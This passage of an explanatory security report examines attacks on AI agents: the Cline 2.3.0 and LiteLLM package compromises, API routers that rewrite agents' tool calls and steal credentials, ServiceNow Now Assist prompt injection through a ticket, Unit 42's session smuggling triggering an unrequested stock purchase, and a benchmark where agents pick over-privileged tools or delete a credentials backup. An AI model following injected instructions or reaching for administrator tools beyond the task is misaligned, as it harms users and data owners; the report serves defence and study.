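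That person's identity and exact route are unknown. Khan saw signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the sorting agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* therefore records that an unknown actor "reportedly" carried out the chain. Rizwan's account shows how the theft was possible but does not establish that it happened that way.

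### How much harm Cline 2.3.0 did

The release was the current version for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:23 a.m. Pacific time, when Cline published a corrected one. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, cites 418,545 downloads in the preceding month and infers that the release probably reached many machines. That number covers the whole package over thirty days, so it is a poor guide to how many people installed this release.

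The two companies disagree about the danger. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs as a permanent background service, which could give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate says that the release neither installed nor started that service. The script supports Plate's account, because its single command only installed the OpenClaw package. Likhith appears to be describing what OpenClaw does once a user has set it up.

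GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. Rizwan adds that nobody accessed users' data and that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The rating reflects what this intruder chose to install. An install script normally runs with the permissions of the user who starts the installation, so the intruder could have used the same token to deliver a command that stole passwords.

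### Which package safeguards would have helped

A developer can pin a package, which means allowing only one exact version until someone changes the pin. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 or Cline to 2.2.3 would have kept out the bad releases. It would not have helped someone who first installed either package after its bad release and pinned the bad version. A pinned package also misses security fixes until someone updates it, and that person has to decide whether the new version is safe.

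Waiting before installing a new version gives others time to find problems. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects versions less than two days old by default, which Likhith justifies by saying that most such attacks are discovered within 24 hours. A two-day wait would have been enough for Cline 2.3.0, because StepSecurity flagged it after 14 minutes and Cline replaced it the same morning. The same wait would have failed with postmark-mcp, because Koi's public report came eight days after the release.

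Users can also tell npm not to run install scripts. This would have prevented the unwanted installation of OpenClaw, since the script was the only harmful change. Some packages need their scripts to finish installing, so users who turn scripts off may need to make exceptions. The setting would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose extra line ran each time the server sent an email.

The remaining two safeguards depend on the publisher. With short-lived publishing credentials, a build service such as GitHub's proves its identity to npm for each release and receives a credential that soon expires. Cline already published this way, as Plate points out, but it had left the older method available, and the old token still worked. Since the incident, Cline has used only short-lived credentials. Had it done so earlier, a stolen token would have been useless by 17 February. An attacker whose code was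 running inside the publishing job could still have released a package during that run. This is one reason Cline also stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

Signed provenance is a cryptographic record that links a package to the source code and the build job that produced it. Cline's earlier releases had such records but version 2.3.0 did not, so a client that refused any release without provenance would have blocked it. Both security companies noticed that the record was missing and that a different account had published the release. Plate doubts that developers could check this by hand, because one package may bring in hundreds or thousands of others. He wants npm and similar programs to do it instead.

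| Safeguard | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Cline 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Stops it | Stops it |
| Waiting two days before updating | Fails | Stops it |
| Turning off install scripts | Fails | Stops it |
| Short-lived publishing credentials only | Fails, because the author published it | Stops the use of the old token |
| Requiring provenance | Stops it only if the user also insists on Postmark's own repository | Stops it |

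Provenance shows where a package came from, but a package from a known source can still do harm. The author of postmark-mcp could have validly signed version 1.0.16, and the provenance record would have linked the package to the author's own code, including the line that added the extra recipient. A user who required a record from Postmark's repository would have rejected the package from its first version, before it did anything wrong. That requirement protects against impostors, but the package would still have met it if Postmark itself had added the line.

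## API routers that rewrote agents' commands

A model router relays messages between an agent and the provider, the company that runs the agent's language model. The model's instructions about which tool to call pass through the router, so the router can change what the agent does without adding any code to the user's machine. Users of postmark-mcp and Cline, by contrast, had installed somebody else's code.

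A company can use a router to reach several providers with one key, switch to another model when one fails, and spread its requests over several accounts. Resellers also use routers to sell access in regions where direct access is restricted or expensive. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of the main study of routers, counts Amazon's Bedrock service as a router, along with LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies can run themselves, and anonymous sellers on online marketplaces.

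### How a router can change a tool call

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for securing routers, describes how they work. A request takes four steps:

1. The user enters the router's address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. The agent sends its request there, using a key that the router issued.
2. The encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request. It can read the user's instructions, any files the agent has included and any passwords in those files.
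3. The router picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches that account's key and sends the request over a new encrypted connection.
4. The provider's answer arrives at the router, which decrypts it, records the usage for billing and sends it on to the agent.

Encryption protects each connection from outsiders but not from the router, because the user chose the router as the other end. Routers can also form chains. A reseller may buy from an aggregator that buys from a larger router, and each of them can read and change the traffic. The user configures only the first router and cannot see the rest.

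Suppose a user asks an agent for a folder to hold this month's reports. The model answers with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text:

`{"tool": "create_folder", "name": "reports"}`

The router changes one word and passes this on:

`{"tool": "create_folder", "name": "receipts"}`

The client, the program that receives the model's answers and runs its tool calls, checks that the call is well formed, that the client has a tool named create_folder, and that the folder name is text. The altered call passes all three checks. The client never received the original, so it has nothing to compare the call with, and it creates the wrong folder. The client's report might expose the mistake to the model, but the report also goes through the router, which could change "receipts" back to "reports".

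A router can change the address of a download or the name of a package as easily as it can change a folder name. Because a coding agent's tools include shell commands and package installation, those changes can do more harm than a wrong folder name, which does little.

The router has no permissions on the developer's machine, but it has a great deal of what Miller and Shapiro call authority there, because it can cause any effect that the agent's tools can produce. An administrator applying least privilege to the router therefore has no permissions to remove on that machine, and can reduce the router's authority only by restricting the agent. The user and the agent asked the router only to pass on an answer, so its edit is the unrequested action.

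### Testing 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers already make such changes. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. The agent's tasks naturally involved shell commands, package installations and file changes. The researchers let every returned tool call run and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious runs as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had replaced a command or package with one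 that an attacker controlled.

They also planted credentials in the traffic as bait, including keys for AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and the private key of a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Somebody used the planted AWS keys that the researchers had sent through 17 of the free routers, and emptied the wallet after its key had passed through one. The researchers saw no misuse of credentials sent through paid routers.

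Two of the free routers injected code selectively. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only in projects written in certain programming languages, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, a setting that developers call YOLO mode. A user who tried either router briefly, approving each command by hand, would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers' tests may also have missed routers that inject code only under conditions the tests didn't create, so the sample may contain more than the nine they found.

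The credential results are harder to interpret. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post about the study, points out that any router in a chain could have leaked the key, or an automated scanner could have picked it up further along. The 17 cases show that sending a key through those routers exposed it, but not who took it.

### How common the behaviour is

The nine routers make up 2.1% of the sample, which is a poor estimate of the rate among routers in general. The researchers looked where they could expect trouble, mostly in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and left out routers that serve large companies or require an invitation. Most of the free routers also use one of two open-source templates. The 28 paid routers are too few to give a precise rate even for their own market. If they had been a random sample, finding one bad router would be compatible with a true rate anywhere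 from about 0.1% to 18%.

The figure also counts a router with one customer the same as a router with ten thousand, so it doesn't measure the share of traffic affected. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that the count excludes what the receiving agent does next. Liu and colleagues ran every command to see its effect, but a user might have refused some.

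Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no injected code when they tested 20 relays in October 2026. They requested code and setup instructions from two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and screened 3,332 answers. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. The two samples also differ, since Wu and colleagues tested only relays that had an English interface and took credit cards or PayPal. They sent single requests and ran no tools, which would not trigger a router that waits for a long or unattended session.

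They did find that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. A client can guard against this by refusing any call it did not allow.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text that providers count for billing) than the provider did for identical requests. The count alone is not enough to tell whether a relay added hidden text to the request or reported a false number.

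In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably in accuracy from the provider's own, compared with two of the other ten. Secretly using a cheaper model would produce such a difference, but so would changing the model's settings or instructions. The gap between the two price groups could also be chance (p = 0.07).

### Traffic that reached deliberately weak relays

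Liu and colleagues also tested how users of an apparently honest router can become exposed. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators frequent. Other people then used the key for 100 million tokens and more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator or someone unconnected with routers had used the key.

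In a larger experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays, some with known flaws on 20 web domains and others with weak passwords at 20 internet addresses. Strangers made more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and some of the decoys became part of working router chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 different credentials.

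In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran tools without asking for approval. Whoever controlled the relay could have changed a command in any of these sessions without anyone having a chance to refuse it. A sandbox on the user's machine could still have limited the damage.

The 91% figure comes from people whose traffic ended up at an insecure relay, so it may not hold for Codex users in general. These people had probably never heard of the decoys, since they would have configured only the first router in the chain. They could not have learned where that router sent their requests by checking its reputation.

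### The LiteLLM compromise

A carefully chosen router can also become malicious if an attacker replaces its code. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they appear to have contained a program for stealing credentials. The program searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company.

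*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains the likely cause. LiteLLM's automated build process ran a security scanner, Trivy, without pinning its version. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in the same environment that held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM. A scanner only needs to read code, so if LiteLLM had applied least privilege to each step of the build, the compromised scanner would not have found the passwords.

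Several accounts give a different cause. *The Cost of Proxies* and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* blame dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks a build into fetching a public package in place of a private one with the same name. The paper by Liu and colleagues describes the incident in the same way. The company's statement contradicts this, and so does OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, which also names the Trivy scan. (The advisory places the scan in a GitHub workflow, while Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, another build service.)

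Help Net Security also presents the incident as a practical example of a router altering commands, but LiteLLM's statement reports only stolen secrets. The attackers could have altered commands too, because they had put their code into the file that runs the router.

The length of the exposure is uncertain. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. By its timeline, FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, when a fault in the malware crashed a machine, about half an hour after LiteLLM's period would have ended. FutureSearch was still adding the other malicious version to its warning at 12:30, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The longer period therefore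 looks more likely. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their machine, which covers both estimates.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the router and everything it needs, escaped because the image pins its dependencies.

In August 2026, LiteLLM also had to repair a confused deputy in its router. A company's staff can hold keys that let them send requests through the router without seeing the company's provider keys. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that anyone with such a key could add a different destination to a request, and the router would send the provider key there. LiteLLM had tried to prevent this with a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check did not cover nested fields. Hardy had rejected a similar repair for his compiler.

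### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues built a router that carried out their attacks and connected it to four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether an answer had arrived unchanged. Altered commands reached them in a valid form every time, and calls with a swapped package name did so 99.6% of the time. These figures measure only delivery, and an approval prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command from running.

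The researchers then tested three defences that a user can add without the provider's help. They used commands they generated themselves, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package name | Change made only under certain conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
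| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate checks each shell command before it runs and blocks any that would download from a domain or install a package the user has not approved in advance. All of its false alarms were downloads from mirror sites missing from the list of approved domains. The package list matters as much as the domain list, because a package with a misspelled name can come from the same trusted registry as the real one.

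The gate's perfect score holds only against attackers who don't try to get around it. In a further test, the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about the gate and either hosted the harmful file on an approved domain or placed a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later. The gate failed every time. It is still worth having because it stops the simplest attacks and adds little overhead, but a user who relies on it has to trust everything that the approved domains host.

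Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns or unusually random text. It does not need a list of approved domains, but its false alarms would be a serious problem. If a router altered 100 out of 100,000 tool calls, then at the measured rates the screen would flag 89 of the altered calls along with about 6,700 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 76 would be a real attack. When the researchers tuned the screen to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

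The log keeps each request and response, the router's address and a hash of the response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It is append-only, so users can't rewrite old entries. After an incident, the log can show which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials they exposed. The hash covers the response the client received, so if the router had already altered that response, the hash matches the altered version.

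### Why the provider would have to sign the answer

All three defences examine the tool call that arrived. This cannot prove where the call came from, because the model may have written a suspicious command itself and a router's replacement may look innocent. Sending a hash with the answer would not help, because the router could change the answer and calculate a new hash. Stricter checks on the encrypted connection would confirm only that the client had reached the router it chose.

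A digital signature would solve this part of the problem. The provider would sign each answer with a private key that the router doesn't have, and the client would check the signature with the matching public key before running any tool. In the folder example, the signature would no longer match once the router changed "reports" to "receipts", and the client could refuse the call.

Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's identity, the tool's name and inputs, and the reason the model stopped writing. It would also cover a nonce, a number the client uses only once, so that a router could not reuse an old signed answer. They compare the scheme to DKIM, which lets a mail system check that a message came from the domain that signed it.

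A valid signature on the provider's answer would not prove that the router had left the request unchanged. If the router added an instruction to the user's message, the provider would correctly sign its answer to the altered message. To detect this, the client would need the signature to also cover the request as the provider received it, so that it could compare that request with the one it sent. Wu and colleagues cite work on linking answers to requests in this way, and on recording the changes that a router makes for legitimate reasons, such as converting between providers' formats.

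In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and they found no signing feature in the MCP specification. Later that year, Wu and colleagues still discussed signed answers as a research proposal that would need providers' support.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes another approach, running the router's forwarding code in a sealed area of the processor. The client can verify which code is running there before it sends anything. This could also keep the router's operator from reading the traffic. But the client can verify only the program that handled the answer, not the answer itself, so it has to trust both the hardware and that program. A chain of routers would need the same protection at every step.

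A router reads the secrets in a request before the provider has a response to sign, so a provider's signature would not have protected the planted AWS keys. Users can avoid that exposure by connecting to the provider directly. If they need a router, they can keep credentials out of the text sent to the model, for example with a separate proxy that adds them only when a tool contacts the service that needs them.

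## ServiceNow assistants that passed work to more privileged agents

An agent can also do more than its own tools allow by asking another agent for help. Many companies run their help desks on ServiceNow's platform, whose AI features, called Now Assist, include agents for jobs such as sorting support tickets. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, reported that text planted in a ticket could lead one of these agents to pass work to a second agent with more capable tools.

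### How one agent finds another

Now Assist agents can work together on a task even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni calls this agent discovery. A background component called the AiA ReAct Engine assigns tasks to agents and passes information between them. When the engine needs another agent, a second component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one.

Discovery depends on three settings, and the defaults allowed it in each case:

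- The language model has to support discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time did.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. The platform put agents in one team automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- The second agent has to be discoverable. The platform marked every agent as discoverable when an administrator published it.

An administrator could therefore create a team of agents without meaning to. The attack also needed tools that run without a person's approval, and the defaults for this were more restrictive. According to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*, customers have to copy and activate the supplied workflows and agents before they will work autonomously.

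### The test with two tickets

Aaron Costello, who did the research for AppOmni, put several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an admin could use. One agent read tickets and summarised them in order to categorise them. Another could read, create and update records, including tickets. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. The test then ran as follows:

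1. The ordinary user opened a ticket and put instructions for AI agents in its description. They called for copying the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary.
2. The admin set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The categorising agent read the instructions, and the platform brought in the record agent, which copied the confidential text across.
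4. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the admin role, and emailed data outside the company. AppOmni doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

Both agents ran with the admin's rights because a Now Assist agent, by default, uses the rights of whoever started the interaction. The record agent had more capable tools than the categorising agent, but no higher rights. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) is misleading on this point because it describes low-privileged agents enlisting higher-privileged ones. AppOmni's second agent already ran with the requester's rights, which a reader of that description might propose as a fix.

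### Why ServiceNow called the behaviour intended

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that its agents were meant to behave this way. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company updated its documentation to state the risks of these settings more clearly. CyberScoop reports that AppOmni also found a separate vulnerability in Now Assist, which ServiceNow patched in October 2025. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

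ServiceNow's answer is defensible. Discovery exists so that an agent can get help with a task it cannot finish alone, and the categorising agent did get help. Customers could also change every setting involved. But clearer documentation helps only administrators who read it, and the automatic teams mostly affected people who didn't know they had one. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since it announced a product for detecting such attacks the same month (AppOmni, 2025), but ServiceNow confirmed the finding.

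### Why every permission check passed

| Step | Whose rights applied | Why the platform allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the planted text | Ordinary user | Users may describe their own tickets |
| Read the new ticket | Admin | The admin may read it |
| Read the confidential ticket | Admin | The admin may read it |
| Copy the text into the new ticket | Admin | The admin may update it |
| Read the copied text | Ordinary user | Users may read their own tickets |

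None of these permissions is a mistake, since the admin needs access to both tickets and a help desk has to let people describe their problems. Yet the ordinary user read a ticket that the access rules withheld from them. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the user had no permission to read the confidential ticket but had the authority to, because other programs would pass them its text.

The admin had asked only for a category, not for anything to be copied, but the record agent was following the instructions passed to it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

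*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a theoretical model of how authority passes between programs, offers a more exact test. Let C₀ be the set of effects the original requester is entitled to cause, whether directly or through others. A program may carry out a request for an effect in C₀ even if the requester couldn't produce that effect alone. For example, a bank customer may cause a payment without having access to the bank's systems. The program is a confused deputy if a request leads it to act on a target the requester chose and the effect is outside C₀.

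The outcome of this test depends on who counts as the requester. The model allows the copying if the requester is the admin, who was entitled to copy text between the two tickets, but forbids it if the requester is the ticket's author, because the copying is then outside C₀. ServiceNow's platform used the admin's identity because the admin had started the agent. To forbid the copying, it would have had to track who wrote each piece of text the agents read and whether that text had prompted the action.

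The platform could instead have recorded what the admin asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent's credential is valid, so the payment service cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment. If the read-only limit had been passed along with the request, the service could have refused. In the ServiceNow test, a limit such as "read this ticket and set its category" would have ruled out the copying even with the admin as requester.

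The second agent is unlikely to use its own judgement to impose the missing limit. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this kind of failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized, and developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. In an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, though those models are now more than a year old.

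### A stock purchase prompted by a reply

In AppOmni's test, an agent that read tickets passed the planted request to one that could change them. In late 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that the agent asked for help can also send a harmful request back. Unit 42 calls this technique agent session smuggling.

The demonstration used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for exchanging messages between agents run by different organisations. Both agents in an A2A session can remember earlier messages, so the agent receiving a request can ask several follow-up questions before it answers. Unit 42 says the attack exploits trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A.

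Unit 42 built a malicious research assistant and a financial assistant that had access to a user's portfolio and a tool named buy_stock. When the user asked the financial assistant for a briefing on AI market news, it delegated the request to the research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent back instructions disguised as requirements for processing the request. The financial assistant followed them and used buy_stock to buy ten shares. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news summary.

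The research assistant needed to know which tools the financial assistant had. In a separate demonstration, it found out by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. The answers disclosed the financial assistant's tools, system instructions and conversation with the user.

Kolhe lists the steps of the purchase correctly but later writes that the research agent "inherited access" to buy_stock. In Unit 42's report, the research assistant never had that access. The difference matters because Kolhe recommends credentials that narrow at each hand-off, so that a research agent that tries to buy shares will fail. Such a credential would not have stopped this purchase, because the financial assistant made the call and was supposed to be able to buy shares. A check that compared the call with the user's request for news could have caught it.

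### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers staged both cases. Unit 42 says it has not observed session smuggling in the wild, and AppOmni describes no attack on a real customer. Costello told The Hacker News that organisations not closely examining their Now Assist settings are "likely already at risk", but he was describing exposure to attack and did not say how many organisations are exposed.

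To attack Now Assist, an attacker needs an account that can open a ticket, and someone with higher rights has to run an agent on that ticket. For session smuggling, the attacker has to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. Unit 42 calls this a low barrier, though a company could raise it by approving each outside agent in advance. Unit 42 also considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. AppOmni's attack succeeded in that kind of setting because the hostile text came from a ticket, so no malicious agent was needed.

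Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Kolhe recounts a finding by security researcher Johann Rehberger about coding agents that share project files. An attacker could use prompt injection to make GitHub's Copilot rewrite the file that lists the MCP servers Anthropic's Claude uses. The next time someone used Claude, it would run the attacker's code. This works even if neither agent discovers the other, so the safeguard has to restrict which files each agent may change.

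### What each remedy changes and costs

Under supervised execution, a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. The admin in AppOmni's test, who had asked only for a category, would have seen a proposal to copy text between tickets. That might have stopped the attack if the admin had read the proposal and not approved it out of habit. Approving actions takes time, and in TechTarget's description of ServiceNow's supervised mode, agents need approval for everything they do. AppOmni recommends supervision only for tools that send email or that create, read, update or delete records, but that still covers much of what a help-desk agent does. Supervision is also little use for jobs that run overnight, when nobody is there to approve them.

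ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a property that cancels this protection by making whole workflows run autonomously, including tools that an administrator had set to require approval. It is off by default, so most customers only need to check that nobody has turned it on.

Separate teams limit which agents the Orchestrator can find. If the categorising agent had been on a team without the record agent, it could still have read the planted instructions, but it could not have got the record agent to carry them out. AppOmni accepts that an attacker could still misuse whatever tools remain on the team. Someone also has to decide in advance which agents each task needs, and a task that unexpectedly needs an agent from another team will stop and wait for a person.

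Administrators can also leave the teams unchanged and make only the powerful agents undiscoverable. This also blocks recruitment, but it can inconvenience users. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* explains that the platform invokes a discoverable agent when it matches what a user has typed, so users might no longer reach a hidden agent by describing their problem. A broader setting turns off discovery for the whole chat assistant, which then answers questions without using any agents.

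Running the second agent with the first requester's rights prevents a different attack from the one AppOmni demonstrated. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes two options. A "dynamic user" agent takes on the rights of whoever invokes it, while an "AI user" agent has its own account with fixed rights, which may exceed the invoker's. An ordinary employee who starts an AI user agent could therefore make it do things their own account doesn't allow, which the dynamic option would prevent. That option made no difference in AppOmni's test because the person who started the agent was an admin. With the dynamic option, some legitimate jobs fail because the requester lacks a right they need. ServiceNow also requires the invoker to meet the access rules of every component assigned to the agent, even those a particular run won't use.

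To prevent actions like the stock purchase, Unit 42 recommends having the user confirm them outside the conversation. The software that runs the agent pauses before a sensitive action and asks the user to approve it through a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification, neither of which the language model can influence. A user who had asked for news would then see a request to buy ten shares. This interrupts the user before every sensitive action, and someone has to decide which actions are sensitive. A rule that covered only purchases would not have prevented the earlier leak, which happened in ordinary replies to the research assistant's questions.

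Unit 42 also suggests comparing each instruction from a remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the instruction strays too far. This could catch an order to buy shares when the user asked only for news. It might not catch a question that sounds relevant, and a strict setting would end some legitimate sessions. Unit 42 gives no measurements for either defence.

### Role masks and a test of multi-step delegation

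An admin's agent doesn't need all of the admin's powers. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that letting every agent inherit a person's full authority violates least privilege. It proposes that an agent should get access only if the person is authorised, but that the person's authorisation shouldn't be enough on its own.

ServiceNow's role masks apply this idea. As ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains, an administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent gets only those that are also among the invoker's. If U is the set of the invoker's roles and M is the approved list, the agent runs with

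U ∩ M

An administrator can set further masks on the workflow and on each tool, and these masks can only remove roles. But U is the set of roles held by whatever invoked the agent, which may not be a person. When a workflow with its own AI user account invokes an agent, U is that account's roles, so the agent can end up with rights that the person who started the workflow lacks.

A role mask could have prevented the attack that made a malicious user an admin, if it had left out the role needed to change other people's roles. It probably wouldn't have prevented the copying, because the record agent needs to read and update tickets. Administrators also have to choose suitable roles for each agent's mask. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that if they switch the feature off, agents inherit all of the invoker's roles.

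Other changes control who may start an agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that before saving an agent, administrators now have to specify who can discover and use it and whose identity it runs under. In its 2026 Australia release, ServiceNow also began refusing access to agents that have no access rule. This is the default on new installations, but customers who upgrade have to opt in. The admin in AppOmni's test was entitled to use both agents, so neither change would have stopped it.

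Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a design in which services check authority along a chain of agents. In their simulation, a healthcare reimbursement passed between four parties, and later parties checked the sender's identity separately from the authority it claimed to have inherited. The design rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. Its security processing took a median of 5.11 milliseconds in a local test, so delay is a weak objection to such checks.

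The study also found that nothing in the design made agents narrow the meaning of the authority they passed on. In addition, the parties proved their authority with a code computed from a shared secret key, and anyone who has the key can create valid codes as well as check them. An authorised party in the middle of the chain could therefore rewrite the authority and produce valid evidence for the new version. Donno and colleagues conclude that later parties need a way to verify where the authority originally came from. In AppOmni's test, that check would have led back to the admin, who had the right to read and update both tickets.

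## Experiments on whether agents choose the least powerful tool

Even after an administrator narrows an agent's roles, the agent may still have several tools that can do the same job, some far more powerful than others. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, call it over-privileged tool selection when an agent picks or switches to a more powerful tool although a less powerful one would be enough. All eleven models they tested did this, at rates from about 3% to 65%.

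### A read-only file tool and an administrator shell

Suppose a user asks which port number a program uses, and the answer is in a file named settings.txt. The agent has two tools. One, read_file, returns the text of a file in the project folder. The other, admin_shell, runs any command with an administrator's rights. The agent can find the answer by calling read_file or by sending admin_shell the command "cat settings.txt", which prints the same text.

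An agent that makes a mistake with read_file gets the wrong text, but one that mistakenly types "cat > settings.txt" into the shell empties the file. A fault in the code behind the shell could also delete anything on the machine after the call, because that code runs with an administrator's rights. Choosing read_file reduces this second risk only if the code behind it has fewer rights than the code behind the shell.

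*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested a similar situation with a harmless request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were junk and one was an old backup of login credentials. Three of the four coding agents it compared deleted the backup. The agents ordered the deletions themselves, so these were not unrequested actions as defined earlier. But a tool that could delete only temporary files would have left the backup in place.

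### How the researchers built the tasks

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. Each consists of a user's request, three standard tools, and three more powerful "risk" tools. Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a risk tool.

To find realistic subjects, the researchers rated about 3,600 existing tools on a five-level privilege scale and chose eight fields where powerful tools are common, such as databases and healthcare. They then had a language model write new requests and tools. A risk tool might use administrator rights, affect more people or systems than the task involves, make a lasting change where a temporary one would do, skip a safety check or expose more data than necessary.

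The researchers kept a tool only if two language models both judged that it could complete its task. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed the scenarios, and a third helped settle disagreements. The reviewers discarded any scenario in which a standard tool was inadequate or the difference in privilege was unclear.

The tools are simulated and return prepared replies. The first call to each standard tool produces a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. Risk tools succeed on the first call. The agent has up to five turns.

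The main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent uses a risk tool before it has tried all three standard tools. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B called the standard enrolment tool, which returned an error and a request to try again. Instead of retrying, the model called admin_force_entry_tool, which enrolled the student and bypassed the usual constraints. This counted as premature use because the model had not tried the other two standard tools.

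### Rates by model

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, seven of which were in the original study. They also counted how often an agent used a risk tool at any point, including after it had tried all the standard tools.

| Model | Premature use, original | Premature use, rerun | Any use, rerun |
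|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
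| GLM-5 | 8.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

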